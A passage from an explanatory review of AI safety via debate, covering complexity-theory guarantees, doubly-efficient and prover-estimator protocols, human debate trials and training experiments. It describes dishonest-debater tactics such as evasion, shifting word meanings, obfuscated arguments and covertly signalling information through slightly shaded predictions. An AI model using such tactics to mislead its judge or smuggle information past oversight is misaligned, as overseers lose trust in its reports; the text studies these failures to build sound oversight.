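The proof of that result repeatedly cuts a long computation in half. Imagine a program whose entire memory fits in 100 bits. It can be in only 2¹⁰⁰ different states, or about 10³⁰, so if it hasn't finished after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Alice claims it finishes with the answer "yes" and states what its memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, either the first half of the computation doesn't lead to that midpoint or the second half doesn't lead from there to "yes". Bob picks a false half, Alice states its midpoint, and they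 continue. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out.

Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE under these rules, because a program with polynomial memory could play through every possible debate by itself, given enough time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that strong players can convince a polynomial-time judge back to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on alternating computation.

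### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16. There are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can test one number but has no time to test all 16, so Alice must divide her count between the two halves of the range. Bob then picks a half she has miscounted.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How Alice divides it | True counts | Bob's choice |
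|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that her figures add up in each round, tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5 and rules against her. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but the two halves must add up to her total, so at least one would still have been wrong. If she had said 6 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

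Doubling the range adds only one halving. For the 18 quintillion numbers below 2⁶⁴, the judge needs to do 64 additions and test one number.

The judge can decide without knowing the count only because Bob knows it and can tell which half is false. In the example, exactly one half was false at each step, so Bob would have reached the false claim with probability 1/16 by choosing at random. With 64 halvings, guessing would succeed about once in 18 quintillion debates.

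### Verifying more and being able to do more

The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, so it concerns how much a judge can verify. Debating doesn't give the debaters abilities they lack. If neither Alice nor Bob can count the primes below 2⁶⁴, arguing about the number won't enable them to. Even a successful refutation may not supply the right answer. When Bob wins, the judge learns that there are not 7 primes below 16, but not that there are 6.

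Suppose the judge and critic are perfect and the proposer answers 20% of questions correctly. Every answer the judge accepts is then right, which is a great improvement for an overseer who couldn't have checked any of them. But the proposer still gives no acceptable answer to the other 80%. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward debaters for admitting ignorance in such cases, provided the admission survives a challenge. Without that condition, a debater could avoid every difficult question by calling it unanswerable.

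Any gain in the debaters' own ability has to come from training. Irving and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. A novice can't judge most of its moves but can count the score at the end of a game, so the rules of Go reliably determine the winner, however strong the players are. AlphaZero used these results to improve its play, and each improvement gave it a stronger opponent and therefore a harder task to learn from.

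Go is a favourable case because the score is the correct verdict by definition, so a player gains nothing by merely seeming to have won. A language model arguing before a fallible judge, however, can win by making a false answer seem true. Irving and colleagues also know of no theory that guarantees self-play will settle on optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying again and wins for a while.

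"AI Safety via Debate" calls its complexity results "analogies only" and doesn't expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE. It does see the results as reason to hope that the judge's limits need not hold the models back. The models' ability would then depend on their size and on how well researchers can train them.

### Making honesty affordable

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. In the halving debate about the 100-bit program, an honest debater may have to simulate 10³⁰ steps to know the midpoint, which a real model can't do. If defending the truth takes an impossible amount of work and inventing a lie takes very little, the dishonest debater will win in training, even though the honest one would win under the theorem's assumptions.

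*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore sets a stricter requirement. The honest debater must be able to win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Such a debate is doubly efficient because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

They also model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reached its answers. They express a task as a plan in ordinary language, in which some steps call for a human opinion. The debaters predict those opinions from what they have learned about people, so human time is used only when the judge asks a real person.

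In the simplest version, the proposer carries out the plan and writes down the result of every step, including its predictions of what people would say. The critic names one step it considers wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, asks a person at most one question, and rules for the proposer if the step is right. If the proposer followed the plan correctly, there is no wrong step for the critic to find. If the proposer's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the critic can find it by carrying out the plan itself.

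For a plan with T steps, each honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the plan's length. One human answer is enough however long the plan is. The proposer may also write the plan, in which case the debate first addresses whether the plan is sound.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanation of this work by its authors, gives the example of Robert Moses. Moses never held elected office, but he drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed the laws without noticing what those phrases did. Checking every phrase of a long bill takes a lot of expert time, but an equally skilled opponent would only have needed to point out the phrases that mattered.

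#### When people disagree

Different people may give different answers to the same question, so in the full protocol the proposer predicts how often people will say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to find out from published studies whether caffeine helps college students learn, and who plans to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The proposer predicts that 75% of people would find such a flaw in one study. The debate then continues with a single answer drawn at random, with a 75% chance of "flawed" and a 25% chance of "sound".

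If the proposer made the draw alone, it could choose whichever answer suited it. Each choice would look plausible, but together they could lead to a very unlikely conclusion. Irving and colleagues noticed this weakness in 2018 but left it unsolved. In the 2023 protocol, separate copies of the two models each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the debaters add the numbers and drop any whole part. For instance, 0.62 and 0.71 add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues with "flawed". The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random.

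If the critic thinks that 75% is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge asks many people about that study. The proposer wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater wins at least 60% of such debates, whichever side it is on. Repeating the debate improves these odds, since a side that wins each of 101 independent debates with probability 0.6 has about a 98% chance of winning the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the main theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

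The amount of human judgement needed now depends on how sensitive the plan's outcome is to small changes in the human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the plan ends in "yes" changes by less than Kδ. For example, a plan might be a checklist of 1,000 independent judgements that ends in "yes" only if every judgement is "yes". If each judgement has a 99.9% chance of "yes", the whole list has a 37% chance. If each has a 99.8% chance, that falls to 14%. Lowering each judgement's chance by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers the whole list's chance by 23 points, so K is at least 230.

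The number of human answers is proportional to K², so it stays constant as plans get longer only if they don't also become more fragile. Even with K = 1, the published protocol checks the disputed prediction to within 1/600, and its formula requires about 20 million human judgements of a single step. A tighter proof might reduce the number, but estimating a percentage to within 1/600 would still take hundreds of thousands of answers. The theorem therefore describes how the number of answers grows with the length of a task, but the number it gives is unrealistic for a debate about caffeine.

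#### What the guarantee leaves out

The proposer must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. But a model may have learned a shortcut from its training data that takes only a few steps, none of which a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that a justification people could follow might then be about as long as the entire training data. Later work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), tries to handle arguments that are too long to write out.

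The protocol also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human opinion on any step that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may attribute too much power to AI systems. Even if the assumption holds, the protocol can only reproduce the conclusion people would have reached by checking every step, so the judge will approve a bad plan if people would have approved it after unlimited checking.

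Even when the verdict is correct, a proposer can shade many predictions slightly without losing, because the judge tolerates small differences between the predicted and actual percentages. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a pattern of such adjustments can convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each adjustment is too small to matter. They propose checking for persistent deviations across several rounds, which catches some of these patterns but gives the judge more work.

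### Why a single adviser may not be enough

For computations with an exact mathematical definition, consultancy could in principle take a judge as far as debate. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge who asks partly random questions can verify the answer to any PSPACE problem with the help of one powerful adviser, even if the adviser is dishonest. The proof fails when some steps of the computation depend on a black box such as human judgement.

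*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the PSPACE theorem for debate still holds when the players can consult a black box. The all-or-nothing checklist shows why the critic matters. If an adviser reports that all 1,000 items passed when one failed, a judge without a critic may have to check nearly all of them to find the failed item. A critic that knows which item failed can point to it.

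But Chen and colleagues also describe conditions under which a single adviser is enough. One is that the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. The adviser would then have to misreport many judgements to support a false conclusion, and the judge can catch one through spot checks. If more than 5% of the reports are false, 60 random checks have at least a 95% chance of catching one. The actual protocols are more elaborate because later questions may depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues prefer using a single adviser because debate requires two equally able models, one of which argues truthfully, and they doubt this is realistic.

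In theory, debate has its clearest advantage over consultancy when a conclusion depends on a few crucial judgements. That advantage shrinks when human answers vary, because doubly-efficient debate then needs the most human answers for these conclusions.

### How little of a debate the judge has to read

The judge in the three-step protocol checks a single step but must also find out which step to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count what the judge reads for both tasks. They define a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be certain of the right answer. The debaters again have unlimited computing power.

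The upper limit comes from treating the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate where she has made a mistake. The judge reads that number, then Alice's output for the gate and the gate's two inputs. An AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1, so if Bob names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and Alice has written 1 as its output, she loses.

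In a circuit with s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to write the number of a gate. The judge reads three more bits at that gate, so the total is at most log₂ s + 3. This limit is 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (about a million) and 43 bits for one with 2⁴⁰ gates (about a trillion).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same trick to the judge. Suppose a judge would normally need polynomial time to reach a verdict on a debate. Alice can write out the judge's calculation and Bob can point to an error in it, so the judge has to check only one gate. The judge can therefore settle any problem that a polynomial-length debate can settle by reading only a logarithmic number of bits. The converse also holds if the judge may receive a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question. With such hints, the problems that a judge can settle by reading logarithmically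 many bits are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the same kind of hint.

A judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can lead to two different choices of what to read next, so reading ℓ bits can lead to at most 2^ℓ places. If the answer depends on every one of the question's n bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so it must read at least log₂ n bits. For a question about a million bits long, that minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs roughly 20 bits for such a question, however complex the problem, but their own method can require more. For example, it takes 43 bits if the judge's calculation uses n² gates.

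Decades earlier, *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) described a voter with time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. According to the summary of their result in Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, a judge who randomly chooses which bits to read can decide any PSPACE problem from a constant number of bits of the debate. This is consistent with the logarithmic minimum, because Debate Query Complexity also counts the bits the judge reads from the question.

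Debate doesn't reduce the debaters' work the way it reduces the judge's. In the million-gate example, Alice still writes a million values and Bob has to check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic limit still holds when the debaters' computing power is limited. Checking three bits against the rule for an AND gate is also much easier than deciding whether one clause of a contract is fair.

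### How far a person resembles the formal judge

The judge in these proofs is slow but follows its rules perfectly, whereas people make mistakes. Repetition helps if the mistakes are random. A judge who independently gets the final step right 90% of the time would be right 97% of the time by taking the majority of three attempts.

A consistent mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a judge wrongly believes 91, which is 7 × 13, to be prime but is right about every other number below 128. There are 31 primes in this range, but Alice claims there are 32. In each of seven halvings, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly disputes that half every time, and the debate ends with the judge declaring that 91 is prime. The judge would score more than 99% on a test of the 128 numbers, yet Alice can always win with this lie. Asking more judges doesn't help if they all share the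 mistake.

Bob could still win if the rules gave him another turn to point out that 7 × 13 = 91, provided that the judge can multiply. Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE theorem that, above some level of judging ability, the debaters' capacity becomes the main limit. They don't know whether people reach that level. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

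The formal judge doesn't have to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that one object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the object is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, because a debater might slip in a step that sounds logical but contains an error.

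The formal judge also doesn't need to follow the whole debate. In the debate about primes, each sum uses figures from a single round. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before someone who can follow only three at a time, and note that the theorem still applies. But people often form an overall impression instead of making a series of small checks. Under the debate rules, one proven flaw can decide the result even if the rest of the losing side's argument is persuasive. In debating competitions, speakers lose credit for leaving opposing arguments unanswered, and a judge who applies that standard to an AI debate may reward the wrong debater.

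The hardest requirement may be an agreed rule for combining the parts of an argument. A false count of primes must contain a false count for one of the halves, because the halves add up to the total. But a judgement about what caused a war, or whether a policy is fair, may depend on many considerations that people weigh without an explicit rule. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They are confident that this works when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but they are not confident that it works in general. If nobody can state how the parts determine the whole, Alice may reach a false conclusion from parts that are all true, and Bob will have no false part to show the judge.

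## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find, and protocols meant to handle them

In the debate about primes, Bob wins because he always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But a critic may know that an answer is wrong without being able to say where the argument for it fails. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried debate with people.

### Trials with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe trials that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People who understood the questions well stood in for AI systems. One debater defended the right answer and stayed honest throughout, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew less physics chose between them. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asked whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a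 large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. It chose this target over a statistical comparison with a baseline because it wanted honesty to have a clear advantage and because failures would show up sooner. The trials therefore produced a list of dishonest tactics and countermeasures, but no accuracy figure to compare with later experiments.

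In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Online workers who judged the transcripts tended to rush, but smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task were unreliable too. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice varied in density, the opponent asked what that meant and raised a new question. Dishonest debaters also split problems up in misleading ways, so that each claim was true but the whole pointed to the wrong answer.

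Barnes and colleagues replaced the free exchange with structured rounds. In each round, the debaters simultaneously wrote arguments of two to four short claims each, then objected to each other's. A debater could accept an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

These rules made vague wording more useful to a dishonest debater. One such debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement increases, or the ice together with the air, whose displacement doesn't change. The debater used the first meaning when the opponent disputed the increase and the second when the opponent disputed the spill.

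Cross-examination addresses this tactic. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made the claim, so the copy doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked. If the copy commits to one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. AI models are easy to copy, but the human debaters had to imitate the rule by replaying a debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long, but only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

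By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on further trials, the list of tactics and rules had grown.

| Dishonest tactic | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Evading questions | Structured rounds that narrow the dispute |
| Making true claims that mislead as a whole | A separate dispute about whether the claims support the answer |
| Shifting the meaning of words | Cross-examination |
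| Returning to the same question to prolong the debate | A small charge for choosing where the debate goes next |
| Overstating confidence | A score that penalises confident errors |

The last rule corrects a flaw in rewarding debaters only for winning. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored how much the evidence favored one debater over the other, which amounts to comparing the logarithms of their probabilities. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

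### A flaw that nobody can locate

These rules left one problem unsolved. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Barnes knew that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water would squirt farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure that this was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

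Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument that has a false conclusion and a faulty step neither debater can find. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a cryptography challenge. Fast tests prove that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X. At least one of these claims is false, but a critic who could reliably tell which, and do the same each time the false claim was split again, could factor the number.

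A judge might see through this example, because checking a primality test is plainly easier than searching for factors. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about their physics questions, because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the ones they were studying and saw no way for a judge to tell these arguments from honest ones.

Their recipe is easiest to follow in logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as not, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend A, the debater picks a new statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". If A is true, so are both claims, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. The debater can split every other claim in the same way. After seven rounds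 there are 128 claims, of which exactly one is false, and a critic who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true has no reason to suspect one claim more than another.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is wrong. The honest critic has other evidence that the conclusion is false but can only pick a step at random, so it exposes the flaw 1% of the time. In the earlier illustration, this means d is 0.01. Even with a judge who never errs, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.99 on average.

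Checking more steps helps, but only gradually. The table is based on the assumption that half of all such arguments are sound and the other half each contain one bad step.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw in a bad argument | Chance that an argument is sound if every checked step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 90 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

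A judge could instead rule against any long argument when the critic insists that it contains an error somewhere. This would stop the obfuscated argument, but a dishonest critic can make the same complaint about a sound proof. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the whole proof has a 37% chance of being right, and the proposer can't rebut this by showing that any particular step is correct. The judge would therefore reject every true answer whose only checkable justification is a long argument that depends on every step. Honest arguments about the physics questions were often like this. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each already had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

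Short arguments avoid the problem because the judge, or a model imitating the judge, can check every step. Robust arguments also avoid it, because their conclusions are false only if many steps are wrong, and spot checks would probably find one of those steps. Barnes and Christiano doubted that these two kinds of argument could justify many important decisions. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could verify with their own resources. In complexity theory, this corresponds to MA, a version of NP in which the checker may make random choices. Most researchers believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

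A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether anyone could find a flaw in the opponent's argument. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected it to fail when an expert's reasons come from experience. After solving many similar problems, a physicist may sense that an approach will get messy but have no step-by-step argument to offer a layperson. Honest debaters may likewise have reached their own answers by shortcuts that the judge has no reason to trust.

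The trials show that skilled people can construct such arguments, but not how hard the flaws are to find. Barnes and Christiano hadn't systematically given the arguments to other experts. In 2025, Barnes thought it plausible that the recipe fails when the debaters' knowledge has enough structure, and that the honest debaters in the trials could have won by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving said in the same discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem.

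### Estimating where the flaw might be

That discussion followed a proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in June 2025. Their protocol turns the critic into an estimator, which states how likely each part of the argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The proposer, called the prover, tries to show that these probabilities are wrong.

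The prover first answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, using a rule for combining them that both sides accept. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how their errors are correlated. The prover chooses the subclaim whose probability seems most wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next claim to split. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining claim.

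Rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities agree from round to round. Suppose it gave a claim a 20% chance, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 100%. The prover gains the difference, 0.8, times the round's stake if it predicted the direction of the error, and loses the same amount if it predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the implied probability. The prover also gets a small initial reward that increases with the probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round so that an estimator can't keep what it gains by lying early.

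For example, a prover may claim that most of twelve studies soundly support a drug, when eight of them do. If ρ is 4 and there is one split, the stakes are 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the split and 1 for the human verdict. A truthful estimator gives the claim a probability of 100%, so the prover receives 1/16.

If the estimator instead says 20%, the opening payment falls to 0.0125. The estimator can then rate the studies truthfully, which implies 100% for the claim and gives the prover 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. Or it can defend the 20% by doubting the studies. Since two of the eight must fail to remove the majority, its mildest option is to spread its doubt evenly and give each study a probability of 80%. The prover then picks one, the human judge confirms it, and the prover earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In both cases the prover's total is 0.2125, so lying leaves the estimator 0.15 worse off.

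The estimator can also defeat the false 100-step argument without knowing which step is bad. Assuming exactly one step is wrong, it gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 99%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the opening payment or the split. In the last round, the prover can say that 99% is too low for a given step. It gains 0.01 the 99 times out of 100 that it is right and loses 0.99 the one time it is wrong, so on average it gains nothing.

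A sound 100-step proof fares little better. The estimator can give the same probabilities, and the prover then earns 0.01, since whichever step it picks is correct. The prover would have earned 0.0625 from a truthful estimator, so the estimator does better by lying when ρ is 4. Raising ρ to 100 gives the estimator a reason to be truthful, but the prover's reward for a true answer then falls to 1/10,000, which is hard to distinguish from the zero it gets for a false one.

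### What the theorem guarantees

The number ρ bounds how sensitive an argument is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument from twelve studies is 4-stable, and the 100-step proof is less stable, with ρ = 100.

The theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the prover's average reward. A prover that can correctly answer every subclaim of a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over the game's random draws, where d is the number of splits, whatever the estimator does. For any prover strategy, some estimator limits the average reward to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. If stable arguments exist for nearly all the questions, a prover that anticipates the estimator's best reply should therefore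 answer nearly all of them correctly. When an argument isn't stable, false answers still lose on average, but true ones may lose too.

The original proof defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities for the subclaims. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

The estimator in the theorem needs more computing power than the prover, and how much more depends mainly on the number of subclaims at each split. For q subclaims, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which for the twelve studies is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. A smaller estimator might be enough, but the theorem guarantees one of practical size only when each split has few subclaims. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not how to train one when the true answers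 are unknown, because the training procedure it uses consults those answers.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the work with public discussion, Irving adds that the estimator must know what the prover knows. A stronger prover could find errors in the estimator's probabilities that the estimator could not have avoided. Irving also accepts that, as in doubly-efficient debate, consistent human biases can make a conclusion unsafe even if someone checks every branch of the argument.

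### The answers it gives up

Barnes replied that the new protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty had always been accepting sound long arguments while still rejecting obfuscated ones, and a judge could already stay safe by rejecting both. Stability rules out any argument in which small errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step.

Li and colleagues show how quickly the resources needed grow as an argument becomes more fragile. In their later protocol, the proposer states whether each subclaim is true, and the critic may object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers. If the objection is correct, the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on it, and the debate continues there. The critic never has to work out which subclaim is false. A single debate with d levels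 catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

The table applies this to a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it, assuming the argument has three levels with the same margin at each.

| Papers said to support the claim | Errors needed to remove the majority | ρ | Debates needed to catch a lie, on average at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
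| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

Checking the entire argument would mean judging 99³ subclaims, or about 970,000, so far less checking is needed when two-thirds of the papers agree. An argument that needs all of its parts gets no such reduction, because its ρ equals the number of parts.

This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee covers each individual question instead of an average over many, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But it covers the same class of questions. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of queries proportional to ρ^d, so better rules of the same kind can't handle fragile arguments either.

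*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove exact claims, such as those in mathematics, in Lean and use the estimator only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would still leave questions with a fragile argument that nobody can formalize, such as whether a long plan has no step that people would object to. Brown-Cohen and Irving don't know how many questions have stable arguments in practice. They point out that a judge may also struggle to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent.

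Barnes sees more promise in a protocol that accounts for what the debaters understand. A mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, and so could find the bad step in a long proof, but nobody can tell which range contains the factors of RSA-2048. A judge who could tell these cases apart could trust the first kind of argument even when it is long. Li and colleagues ask whether a critic who can solve the same problems as the proposer could overcome the limit they describe. Neither Barnes nor Li and colleagues have a protocol that uses the debaters' abilities in this way.

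### Training language models on the game

Most of this theory concerns which answers a judge can certify if the debaters play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that scalable oversight research should focus on what models can learn. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) studied this question in practice by training models to play the prover-estimator game.

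They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In each run, the prover and the estimator started as copies of the same model. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with passages of up to several thousand words. The prover defended a candidate answer by splitting it into subclaims. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge at the end.

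Guan and Hou trained the estimator at every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers, and penalized it for drifting far from the original model.

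Neither model clearly improved. With the smallest models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. The larger models gave similar results, with the prover's reward close to zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

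Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way reinforcement learning changes a model, and reject the explanation that their models were too small. Their results don't establish this. The main runs lasted at most 100 iterations, which allowed about 20 updates of the prover. The prover barely changed, so these runs show little about how the incentives would have shaped it with more training. One would also expect incoherent subclaims and uninformative probabilities from models that can't yet do the task. Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among their study's limitations. Running the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 iterations took four days, so they couldn't easily test whether more training would help.

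The experiment also departed from the theorem because the prover and estimator weren't playing a zero-sum game. The estimator learned to give accurate probabilities rather than to minimise the prover's winnings. Guan and Hou describe two comparison conditions, direct answering and a debate with an ordinary critic, but report no results for either and don't give the accuracy of the final answers. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the estimator made training harder.

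The protocol is probably partly to blame, because it guarantees so small a reward for telling the truth. With ρ at 4 and three splits, the guarantee is 1/256, or about 0.004. If the prover's reward typically varies by 0.4 from one debate to the next, the uncertainty in its average over 10,000 debates is still about as large as the guarantee itself. Errors by the final judge make the reward for truth even harder to detect. Guan and Hou found that their rewards were only weakly related to whether answers were correct.

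They propose first making the final verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the two models adapt to each other. The last step would be a test with deliberately hidden flaws. Their experiment included no such test, so it doesn't show whether an estimator can handle obfuscated arguments, which is what Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed it to do.

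## Experiments without a judge: whether models answer better after discussing

The simplest way to test whether argument improves answers is to let several models discuss a question with no judge and no reward for winning. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of discussion, mostly using three copies of ChatGPT. Each copy first answered alone, then received the other copies' solutions and was asked to update its answer using them. This exchange could be repeated for several rounds.

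One of their problems describes a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly counted 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. Another guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. After reading the first copy's solution, it corrected the number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After one more exchange, it also answered 595.

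Discussion raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% to 81.8%, and on grade-school word problems from 77.0% to 85.0%. A majority vote among the copies, without discussion, reached 69.0% and 81.0%. But each copy answered only once for the vote and at least twice for the discussion, so the comparison favoured discussion. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. A vote among those first answers could not have produced the right answer, although a few more attempts might have.

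### What voting achieves alone

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and makes five independent attempts. The majority answer is correct if at least three attempts are, which has probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. With nine attempts it is 73%, even though no attempt draws on any other.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model is right 40% of the time and never makes the same mistake twice, the right answer wins a vote over five attempts whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time.

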